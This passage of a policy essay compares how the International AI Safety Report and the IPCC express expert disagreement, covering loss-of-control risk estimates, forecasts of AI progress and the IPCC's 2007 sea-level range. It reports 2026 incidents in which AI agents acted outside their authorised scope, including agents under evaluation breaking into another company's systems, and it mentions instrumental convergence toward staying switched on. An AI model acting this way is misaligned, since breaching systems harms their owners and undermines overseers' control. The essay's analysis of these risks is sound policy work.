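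It may explain more among AI researchers who have never taken part in such a debate. Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety concepts and their reactions to common arguments. He found two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool that people can control and another that saw it as an agent that they might not be able to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. This is the idea behind the coffee robot. The experts who knew least about such concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk.

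Field takes this to mean that gaps in knowledge influence how experts judge the risk. Concern could also come first, since people who worry about a risk are more likely to read about it. Field cannot separate the two explanations because he surveyed each expert only once. The adversarial collaboration gives some reason to doubt that teaching the concepts would change experts' judgments much, although superforecasters who enjoy weighing probabilities may react differently from busy engineers.

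Field also found that 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That is much closer to a consensus than anything the International AI Safety Report says about expert opinion on future loss of control. It is consistent with the report's "modest likelihood" camp being large, since people can think a risk deserves concern without thinking it likely. A survey of 111 self-selected respondents on AI safety can't settle the matter, but it suggests that describing three camps of "some" experts obscures a lot of agreement.

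The forecasts from the tournament and the collaboration date from 2022 and 2023, before developers built the AI agents of 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the collaboration with today's systems. Bengio and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on the 2026 edition, but that work was on forecasts of AI capabilities. The chapter on loss of control gives no probabilities.

### The case against risk probabilities

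One defence of leaving the numbers out is that they are too unreliable to be useful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Narayanan was a senior adviser to all three editions of the report, and Kapoor was in the writing group in 2025 and 2026. There is no public evidence that they influenced the wording on loss of control, but their argument fits it well.

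Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. Forecasters can count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but AI has never wiped out a species or taken over a society. They can use a well-tested theory, as astronomers do to calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody has such a theory of advanced AI. The third way is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

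Supporters of forecasting reply that some people have shown good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of them happens, the second forecaster looks better. But even if the first forecaster were exactly right, there would be a 37% chance (0.99^100) of seeing no disasters. It would take several hundred cases to tell the two apart with any confidence, and human extinction can happen at most once, after which no one could score the forecasts.

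They recommend that governments adopt policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They reject using the estimates to justify drastic measures, such as severe restrictions on AI development.

Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, argued in an 80,000 Hours interview about the tournament, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that disagreement in such a complicated area of policy is much harder to discuss without a set of probabilities to refer to. People who call a risk "real" may have 0.1% or 50% in mind, and they can argue for hours without noticing the difference.

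*The Economics of p(doom)* treats the published estimates as rough guesses and does not predict which is right, given the "immense uncertainty". It builds scenarios around them and considers how much a society should be willing to pay to remove the risk in each. A minister could use this to find out whether a policy makes sense if the risk is 1% or only if it is 30%, without knowing which figure is correct.

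Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat a median from the persuasion tournament as a measurement of the danger. An assessment that printed "3%" in its summary would encourage ministers to multiply it by the cost of a catastrophe and take the result seriously. But the report also has to describe what experts think, and the estimates are evidence of that. The gap between 20% and 0.12% shows that two groups of people disagree widely, however poor their reasons may be.

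Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesses either. When an expert calls loss of control "likely", her judgement rests on the same evidence as if she had said 70%. It is just as unreliable, but the word makes that harder for readers to notice. It is hard to see why putting an estimate into words would make it good enough to print. The report could give the range of estimates, explain what the experts based them on and warn readers against using the middle of the range.

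### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Experts disagreed about the future, but the part of the passage they agreed on seemed safe to state. Between July and September 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in several incidents. In one, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

The February 2026 edition predates these incidents, and the next edition is not yet out. The most significant response so far has come from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a short assessment of the Hugging Face breach on 21 September. The panel found that stopping the incident does not guarantee that humans can reliably keep AI agents under control today.

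This is compatible with the finding that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, because the definitions differ. The UN panel defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The International AI Safety Report also requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. People stopped the agents in this case, so the incident doesn't meet the report's definition. The panel declined to predict a severe loss of control, but warned that this uncertainty was not evidence that AI would remain controllable.

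Bengio's own comments go further towards a revision. In February, he and his colleagues listed three factors that would allow loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully and an environment that gives AI systems the opportunity. In September, he said that "all three" had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The February chapter had described most of the relevant behaviour as rudimentary and seen in laboratory settings. That part of the evidence is now out of date, even if the conclusion drawn from it can still be defended.

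No one on the UN panel or among the report's contributors appears to have formally withdrawn the agreed finding. It would be hard to say when they should. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that experts do not agree on which capabilities, or what level of them, would be enough for loss of control. Experts can agree that a system is far from capable enough without agreeing on what would be enough, but this gets harder as systems get closer. Some contributors may soon think that AI is capable enough while others think it is still years away, and the report would then have to describe current systems as it describes future ones, with "some experts" on each side.

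## How the report describes disagreement about the pace of AI progress

Much of the dispute over loss of control is about how fast AI will improve. Each edition of the report has given ministers a range of possibilities, from little or no progress to a great deal, rather than a clear statement about pace.

| Edition | Period | Slow end | Fast end | What the summary attributes the range to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
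| May 2024 (interim) | The coming years, "even in the near future" | Slow progress | Extremely rapid progress | Disagreement among experts |
| January 2025 | The coming months and years | Slow progress | Extremely rapid progress | Disagreement among experts |
| February 2026 | Up to 2030 | A plateau | Dramatic acceleration | Uncertainty |

The interim version gave some indication of how strongly experts held these views. Bengio wrote in its highlights that some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. These positions overlap, because an expert can expect a slowdown and still consider extremely rapid progress possible. In January 2025, Bengio omitted these likelihoods from the headline finding and wrote that advances could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid".

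A year later, Bengio and colleagues extended the low end of the range to include a complete stop, even though AI had improved quickly since the interim version. They wrote that progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically". The range is probably wider partly because it covers four years instead of a few months, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. The summary also no longer attributes the range to experts, the same change they made to the passage on loss of control. Readers learn only in the chapter on future capabilities that there is "little expert consensus" on which trajectory is most likely.

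### Whether scaling will be enough

The range reflects a dispute about scaling, which means training AI models with more computing power and data. Researchers have found that as models grow, they get better by a predictable amount at guessing the next word in a text. Nobody has proved that these regularities, called scaling laws, must continue to hold. They also don't predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, which is usually what a government wants to know.

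In the interim version, Bengio attributed the dispute to different interpretations of the same evidence. Some researchers thought that scaling had already brought real gains in understanding and reasoning. They expected that much more computing power, perhaps with moderate new ideas, could produce AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Others thought that systems built on deep learning, the dominant method, lacked essential parts of intelligence, such as causal reasoning, common sense and the ability to form abstractions from limited data. In their view, more computing power would not supply these abilities, and progress would require conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and could take many years.

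This is a good explanation of why experts disagree, and it suggests they could settle the matter by scaling the models up and seeing whether the weaknesses go away. Developers did scale them up, but the examples of weaknesses changed with each edition of the report. In 2024 they included common sense and factual accuracy. In 2025 they were unreliability at acting in the physical world and at long tasks on a computer. By 2026 experts were disagreeing about whether gains in reasoning would carry over from mathematics and programming to fields such as law. Sceptics could fairly say that they had always had a deeper problem in mind, and optimists could say that scaling kept removing the examples. Bengio and colleagues do not report which of the earlier weaknesses scaling had overcome, though that would have helped a minister judge whose predictions had been better.

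Experts also disagree about whether developers can keep scaling. In 2024 Bengio reported that large technology companies had enough cash to make training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger, but that data, electricity and chips might run short. By 2026 he and his colleagues were more confident about the physical limits, and concluded that growth at current rates was technically feasible until around 2030 if investment continued. Nobody knew whether it would. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing power, and projections for the next generation ranged from $1 billion to $10 billion.

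The key points at the start of the chapter give a possible 125-fold increase in training compute by 2030, while the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. At the chapter's rate of fivefold growth a year, these figures correspond to three and five years of growth (5³ = 125 and 5⁵ = 3,125). The authors do not explain the difference, and a minister who quotes the wrong figure would be out by a factor of about 25.

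### What a range this wide tells a minister

The range in the 2026 report excludes almost nothing. It includes progress that is slower than before, about the same or much faster, and leaves out only a modest acceleration. The same range could describe AI in 2015 or batteries today.

The range also omits the probability that progress will be extremely rapid, which is the number that matters most for loss of control. An expert who puts that probability at 5% and one who puts it at 50% could both accept "anything from slow to extremely rapid".

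A minister reading the report learns that she shouldn't rely on a single forecast. Bengio and colleagues call contingency planning across multiple scenarios "essential", which is useful advice for a government that has been assuming AI will stay as it is. But she can't prepare equally for a plateau in AI progress and for AI that outperforms people at most mental work, so she still needs some idea of how likely each is.

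The wide range may accurately reflect what people knew. Bengio wrote in 2024 that there was no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress, and a narrower range might have been wrong. But the authors could have kept both ends of the range and still indicated how much weight experts gave to the possibilities between them.

### A signed note and two updates

In January 2025, Bengio, the report's chair, added a late note about OpenAI's o3 model to the front of the report. He called the o3 test results evidence that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate".

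Unlike the headline range, this sentence favors one side, and Bengio gave his reasons. o3 had done significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. The results suggested that developers could overcome some earlier limitations by letting a model use more computing power on each problem, which is directly relevant to the dispute over scaling. He also admitted that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought one of the abstract reasoning tests was out of reach.

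An admission like this is difficult to make in a text by 96 experts. "Some experts were surprised" would have been true but wouldn't have identified them. Because Bengio signed the note, a minister can see that a named scientist changed his mind and why.

The rules gave Bengio the final say on the wording of the main text, so he could have rewritten the range himself. But the panel and outside reviewers had commented on a draft that predated o3, and would presumably have expected to see any change to a headline finding. The note let him publish on time without claiming their support. Footnotes to the range in the key findings referred readers to the note.

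Bengio's note is one person's opinion. He gave no probability, and a reader can't tell how many of the other contributors agreed with him. The o3 results came from the company that had built the model, and he acknowledged that there was no public information about how it would perform on open-ended real-world work. Still, his judgement held up well. A year later, he and his colleagues wrote that developments had been largely consistent with the "rapid" trajectories in the 2025 edition. That edition had presented a range of trajectories without giving any part more weight than another.

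By then the team had begun to publish additions between editions. The first, *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out on 15 October 2025 and covers new capabilities and their implications for risk. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the report's leaders explained that reasoning models were a recent development with uncertain implications when the January edition came out. Nine months later, millions of people used them every day without finding them remarkable. In the press release, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio said that capabilities had continued to evolve "rapidly and consistently". This is a firm statement about pace, but it concerns the previous nine months, which are easier to agree on than future progress.

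The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced the second update, on risk management and technical safeguards, on 25 November. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *First key update* (2025) still listed only two updates after a revision in June 2026. So the report's team had apparently published none since the February edition, and several of that edition's figures were quickly going out of date.

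### Four scenarios from the OECD

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues tried to make the range more specific by working with the OECD and including four scenarios from one of its working papers.

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) built the scenarios from published research, past trends and interviews with nine experts, then had a wider expert group review them. They scored AI on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling physical objects, on a scale where five is roughly human level. AI in late 2024 scored two or three on every ability. They then described what AI might be able to do in 2030 and what would have to happen before then.

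| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What would lead to it | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs a lot of help | Current methods reach their limits, investment drops or no major breakthroughs arrive | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant on clearly defined tasks | Scaling continues with lower returns, and reasoning generalises less well than developers hoped | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
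| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Larger training runs and new methods overcome current limits | The doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work and pursues broad goals independently | Breakthroughs and AI's own contributions to AI research speed up development | DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 |

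These descriptions are much more useful than "slow" and "rapid". A minister can ask her officials whether AI is doing month-long tasks yet, or whether investment has fallen, and judge from the answers which scenario is becoming more plausible.

Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities because they considered the future too uncertain, but they did ask the experts what they expected. The answers for 2030 clustered in the two middle scenarios, slower progress and continued progress, though all the experts thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some expected AI to reach the abilities in the fastest scenario only decades later. Bengio and colleagues left out the clustering and presented all four scenarios simply as plausible. A handful of interviews is thin evidence about a whole field, but the range had lacked this kind of information since 2024.

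The interviews were not an independent check on the report, although Bengio and colleagues describe the scenarios as "expert- and evidence-informed". Seven of the nine experts were Bengio and six of his senior advisers, and an eighth worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which provides part of the report's secretariat. Hobbs and colleagues also thanked the report's writers for their input.

The UK government has since published its own set of scenarios, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. *AI Scenarios 2030* also presents its scenarios as tools for testing policy, not as predictions, but it adds that AI will clearly have "a profound impact by 2030". This could prove wrong, for example if AI progress stalled and few organisations found much use for the AI that already existed.

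### Forecasts with numbers

The fourth OECD scenario depends largely on whether AI can speed up AI research. Hobbs and colleagues note that developers already use AI to write code and produce training data, and that AI has helped improve algorithms. But automated researchers would still need computing power for their experiments, and the easiest discoveries may run out. Bengio and colleagues also found mixed evidence. On one set of research engineering problems, AI agents did better than people on two-hour tasks but worse on eight-hour ones.

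The report quantifies this dispute with the Forecasting Research Institute's pilot study, in which specialists put the chance of a sudden acceleration at 20% and superforecasters put it at 8%. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long research projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the specialists were already at 20%.

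The conditional forecast is probably the most useful number in the chapter. It shows which observation would bring the superforecasters close to the specialists' current view, though the specialists might raise their own estimate too. The chapter on loss of control has no crux this clear.

Bengio and colleagues also included the institute's forecasts of AI's mathematical ability and electricity use. Experts gave an even chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Their median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

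### What happened in 2026

The mathematics forecast was out of date before the end of the year. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had corrected many of the problems in June, so the score isn't strictly comparable with the ones the experts were forecasting. But a model that solves nearly all the research-level problems can probably solve more than three quarters of the undergraduate-level ones, and the experts had given AI only an even chance of doing that by 2030.

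The report's figures for the length of tasks AI can complete went out of date almost as fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which AI succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. Bengio and colleagues used a 2025 study in which this length had doubled about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days for a 50% success rate. A later correction by METR cut recent models' results by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for an 80% success rate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

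This difference grows large over several years. Suppose that in January 2026 AI could complete half-hour tasks 80% of the time, the report's figure. If that task length doubles every seven months, it will reach 58 hours by January 2030, or about seven working days. If it doubles every 4.2 months, it will reach nearly 1,400 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. Neither trend has to continue, but the report projected only the slower one.

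Even the OECD's fastest scenario looks cautious on this measure. Hobbs and colleagues assumed that each doubling would happen 10% faster than the one before. If that means 10% less time and the first doubling takes seven months, n doublings take

7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

Starting in October 2025, when their evidence ends, the doubling time would fall to 4.2 months after 28 months, in early 2028. Researchers were already reporting that pace by the spring of 2026. (The formula also makes tasks infinitely long after 70 months, so it can't be a literal forecast.)

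None of this shows that the fastest scenario is coming true, because that scenario also requires human-level creativity, social skills and learning on the job. METR's tasks are tidier than real work, where information is often incomplete and people have to coordinate. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%, although software developers believed the tools were making them more productive. METR also has trouble measuring the newest models, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

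The events of 2026 make a plateau at the level of late 2025 very hard to defend, since AI passed that level within months. A later plateau is still possible, and Hobbs and colleagues allowed for AI to advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop. A minister could reasonably lower the scenario's probability each time its start date has to be pushed back.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concluded from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect faster progress than the panel does, but it is less clear how much faster, because a model can do well on benchmarks long before it can do a whole job.

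*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June 2026, reports when the panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The panel's median probability that AGI would arrive before 2100 was 80%, so a single forecaster with the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

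The AI Futures Project considers much faster change plausible. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. The 23-year gap between this date and the panel's measures their disagreement only roughly, because a scenario isn't a median forecast and the two dates refer to different achievements. AI that can do the work of a research laboratory might still be worse than the best tenth of lawyers, so both dates could be right. The remaining disagreement is about how quickly automated AI research would lead to AI that can do everything else.

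### A joint paper on automated research

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Bengio, Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a joint paper on this prospect. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), they wrote that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

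Signatories only had to accept that the extrapolations existed and were worth reporting, not that they would prove correct. The statement is therefore much weaker than an agreed finding that AI will automate such projects. It is still more informative than the 2026 range because it specifies a kind of work and a date, so anyone can check it in mid-2028. The work is also close to the condition in the pilot study that more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate of a sudden acceleration.

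The joint paper's authors chose to take part, so researchers who expect progress to stall had little reason to join them. Some also work for companies that benefit when investors believe in rapid progress. Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that experts had little consensus on the pace of AI. The joint paper doesn't contradict that, since its 20 authors could agree even if the field as a whole was divided.

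## How the IPCC agrees its findings, and what its 2007 sea-level range left out

Bengio and colleagues gave ministers a range for AI progress without indicating which part of it was most likely. IPCC authors have to state how sure they are of each key finding, using words from a fixed list. Governments then approve the summary sentence by sentence before the IPCC publishes it. This method has produced very firm statements about human influence on the climate. In 2007 it also produced a range for sea-level rise that left out future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which coastal planners had most reason to worry about.

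### From the outline to the approved summary

The IPCC (2013) sets out its procedure in an appendix to its governing principles. A full assessment has three main volumes, each from a different working group, and a volume goes through roughly these steps:

1. Experts meet to draft an outline. Member governments decide whether to commission the report, and they agree its scope, schedule and budget.
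2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The working group's elected bureau picks the teams, aiming for a range of scientific views, a spread of regions and some newcomers.
3. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review, normally for eight weeks.
4. The authors revise it, and both governments and experts review the second draft for at least eight weeks.
5. The authors prepare the final draft, and governments send written comments on its summary for policymakers.
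6. Government delegates meet, approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters as a whole.

In their account of how the IPCC writes its reports, Hicks and Ward counted 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors for one volume of the 2013 assessment. Review editors check that a chapter's authors have properly addressed the comments on it, and they can't have written any of that chapter. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can look up how the authors answered an objection, which readers of the AI report cannot do.

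Governments "approve" the summary after discussing every line. They "accept" the chapters without discussing every line, which means only that they find them comprehensive, objective and balanced, and the cover of each volume must include the words "not approved in detail". The senior authors advise on whether the summary still matches the chapters. A government can press to soften or remove a sentence, but the rules don't let it insert one that the chapters contradict. The chapters sometimes change too. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), authors may edit accepted chapters to keep them consistent with the summary, as long as they identify the changes in writing.

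Governments allow five to seven working days to agree the synthesis report, which combines the three volumes in a summary of five to ten pages and a longer text of 30 to 50. Velasco and colleagues write that line-by-line approval slows the work, brings political negotiation into a scientific summary and may let governments influence which findings the text emphasises or softens.

The benefit of having governments approve the IPCC's summary is that they find it hard to reject later. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025), in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, describe the approved summary as the official view of climate change, which negotiators at UN climate talks usually don't question. But when the IPCC finished its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States declared that its approval of the summary did not mean that it endorsed all the findings.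 Skea (2025), who chairs the IPCC, reproduced this statement in his lecture *Aspiring to consensus*.

### How authors rate a finding

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defined confidence and likelihood, the two scales that IPCC authors use.

To assign a confidence level to a finding, IPCC author teams rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate how far the evidence and the experts agree, as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose a confidence level, from very low to very high. Confidence rises as the evidence and agreement improve, but there is no formula for combining the ratings, so two teams with the same pair could reasonably choose different levels. A confidence level is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not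 mean 80% or any other number.

If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, IPCC authors should not give a confidence level. They write "limited evidence, low agreement" and explain why in the chapter. This is a very short way to report disagreement, but a minister can't learn from the label alone what the positions are.

The likelihood scale does use numbers. Authors can base them on statistics, on models or on the judgement of experts.

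| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

One of Skea's examples shows how to read the scale. The IPCC found that 2030 emissions under the pledges countries made before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow "would make it likely that warming will exceed 1.5°C" this century. "Likely" means that the IPCC puts the probability at 66% or more, which leaves at most about a one-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C. The estimate assumes that countries do what they pledged. The IPCC stated no confidence level for this finding, which the guidance allows only when the authors' confidence is high or very high.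 A minister who knows this rule can therefore tell that the authors think the evidence is good.

A minister who doesn't know the rules will see only the word "likely", and experiments have found that readers often take it to mean a different probability from the one the authors intended. Authors can also overuse the scale's terms. Skea criticised a sentence in the 2014 synthesis report describing some emission paths as "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming under 2°C. On the scale, that means a chance of at least 33%, which would have been easier to read.

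In the guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and then become overconfident in it, and that they can anchor on the numbers in the previous report. This applies to any group of experts who have to agree on a text. They suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts, which would record how much the team disagreed before it reached its collective view. A similar poll of the AI report's contributors would have been very useful. But they did not ask authors to publish these estimates.

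### Dissent under the IPCC's rules

The IPCC's rules require its authors to report disagreement as well as consensus. In its procedures, the IPCC tells lead authors to identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support", along with the arguments for them. They are also "required to record" scientifically valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus. Where significant differences remain, review editors have to make sure that an annex describes them. The 2010 guidance also advises each team to work out early where it will need a collective view and where it should describe a range of views.

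These duties resemble paragraph 8 of the AI report's rules, under which authors explain where and why experts disagree. But the IPCC also requires a view to have significant support in the evidence before it is included. The AI report sets no comparable threshold for the phrase "some experts".

Governments can also dissent. Under the tenth of its governing principles, the IPCC must make every effort to reach consensus on a report, and if it fails, it must explain the differing views and record them on request. The summary of the 2007 volume on reducing emissions included a statement that nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030, up from 16% in 2005, at carbon dioxide prices of up to $50 a tonne. A footnote reads "Austria could not agree with this statement." Tuvalu added a footnote objecting to the words "low costs" in a passage on forests because, according to the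 underlying chapter, costs could rise significantly.

Such a footnote is more useful to a minister than the appendix of differing views in the interim AI report, because it appears on the same page as the disputed sentence and shows that the objection came from one government among nearly 200. Tuvalu's footnote also points to the evidence, but not every objection is about evidence. Saudi Arabia accepted the 2018 report only on condition that the IPCC record its complaint that references to national climate pledges were outside the report's mandate.

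Delegates who can't agree on a term sometimes agree on a footnote defining it instead. Skea collected several of these footnotes under the heading "Beam me out of here". One, from the sixth assessment, defines "unabated" fossil fuels as those used without measures that substantially cut their emissions, such as capturing at least 90% of a power plant's carbon dioxide. The definition probably helped readers as well as delegates, since the operator of a coal plant that captured only 20% could otherwise have called it abated.

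The popular belief is still nearly right about what ministers read. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) reports that two of the main volumes in the latest assessment ran to more than 2,000 pages and the other to more than 3,000. Those volumes contain most of the authors' accounts of disagreement, while the summary consists largely of rated findings. The 2026 AI report has the same weakness on loss of control, where the dispute among experts appears only in the chapter.

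### Human influence on warming, 1995 to 2021

The IPCC's method works best on a question that the panel can revisit for decades. In every report, the panel has assessed whether people are warming the climate, and its wording has become firmer each time.

| Year | Key words | Probability on the 2010 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence" suggests "a discernible human influence on global climate" | None given |
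| 2001 | Most of the warming over the last 50 years is "likely" due to greenhouse gases | At least 66% |
| 2007 | Most of the warming since the mid-20th century is "very likely" due to greenhouse gases | At least 90% |
| 2013 | "extremely likely" that human influence was "the dominant cause" | At least 95% |
| 2021 | "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | Stated as fact |

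The 2001 and 2007 reports predate the 2010 scale but used similar definitions. The IPCC (2007) recounted the first two steps itself, noting that its original 1990 assessment had contained little observational evidence of human influence. RealClimate's *The IPCC AR5 attribution statement* (2013) presents the 2007 sentence alongside its successor. The 2021 wording is in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements*.

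A government that wanted to wait for better evidence in 1995 could later see, from changes of one or two words in the IPCC's finding, how much stronger the case had become. Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) calls this progress slow and methodical. The AI report has no such series of findings. Its description of expert opinion on loss of control changed twice in two years, and readers can't tell whether the experts changed their minds or only the wording changed.

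The IPCC's five sentences on human influence differ in what they claim as well as in how certain they are. In 1995 the IPCC claimed only that human influence was detectable. From 2001 to 2013 it claimed that human influence had caused most of the warming. In 2021 it returned to a more modest claim, which is easier to be certain of, that people have warmed the planet, without the word "most" or "dominant". A separate sentence in the same summary gives a best estimate that attributes practically all of the observed warming to people. The evidence did get much stronger over these 26 years, but the five sentences don't form one probability climbing from "suggests" to 100%, because they answer slightly different questions. Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, a comparison of the 2021 summary with the one before, describes the 2013 finding as a 95% to 100% certainty "that humans were warming the planet". The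 IPCC had actually been that sure of a stronger claim, that people were the main cause.

Line-by-line approval added the governments' agreement, which the authors could not have supplied themselves. Ed Hawkins, who helped write the 2021 report, told reporters that the sentence was a statement of fact and that "every government agreed to that". Those governments included major oil exporters, which had strong reasons to resist it.

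### The sea-level range of 2007

Sea-level rise was harder to project. By 2007, scientists could model the expansion of warming water and the melting of glaciers reasonably well. But the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica also lose ice when glaciers slide faster into the sea, and satellite measurements had recently shown several glaciers speeding up. In its list of key uncertainties, the IPCC (2007) acknowledged that models did not yet exist for some of the processes that could cause large, rapid changes of this kind.

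The authors could not agree on how to quantify rapid changes in ice flow, so they left them out of the range. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, reproduces the summary's table, in which the results are headed "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The projected rise by the 2090s, compared with the end of the 20th century, was 18 to 38 cm for the lowest emissions scenario and up to 59 cm for the highest.

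"Excluding" did not mean that the authors had left the ice sheets out altogether. They estimated how much of the current ice loss came from the recent speeding up, and assumed that this amount would continue unchanged. The IPCC (2007) chapter also tried two other assumptions:

- The speeding up might be a temporary adjustment that fades, with an e-folding time of 100 years. That means that about 37% of the extra loss would remain after a century. The projected rise would then be 2 cm smaller.
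- The speeding up might be a response to warming, and grow as the planet warms. The IPCC (2007) calculated that this would add 10 to 20 cm to the top of the range.

With the larger addition, the top of the range would have been 59 + 20 = 79 cm. The IPCC did not present this as a limit either. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* quotes it as saying that "larger values cannot be excluded", but that it understood these effects too poorly to assess their likelihood or give a best estimate or an upper bound.

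This caveat was honest, but the number beside it was easier to repeat. The top of the range in the previous assessment, in 2001, was 88 cm. RealClimate found articles reporting that the IPCC had cut its projection from 88 cm to 59 cm, and some that put the new figure at 43 cm. The comparison was wrong for several reasons. The 2001 range ran to 2100, while the new one was for the average of the 2090s. The 2007 ranges were also narrower by design. According to a footnote in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, they cover 90% of the probability, whereas some of the 2001 ranges covered 95%. The new range also left out part of the risk, as the IPCC had told readers. A minister who read only the newspaper would have concluded that the danger had shrunk by a third, in a year when scientists were becoming more worried about the ice.

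The same footnote made the range easy to misread, even for someone who studied the summary carefully. According to the footnote, there is a 5% chance that the true value lies above a given range, unless the text states otherwise. For sea level, the 5% applied only if the ice did not speed up further, but this condition appeared only in a few technical words in the column heading.

An invented example shows how much this condition could matter. Suppose that, under the highest emissions, there was a 30% chance that the ice would speed up substantially, and that the sea would then be as likely as not to rise by more than 59 cm. The overall chance of exceeding 59 cm would be

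0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.185,

or 18.5%. A planner who built a sea wall for a 5% risk of flooding would face nearly four times that risk. The authors had no basis for choosing the 30%, which is why they didn't do this sum. Leaving it out did not make the 30% zero, but that is how many readers took it.

### Whether consensus makes assessments too cautious

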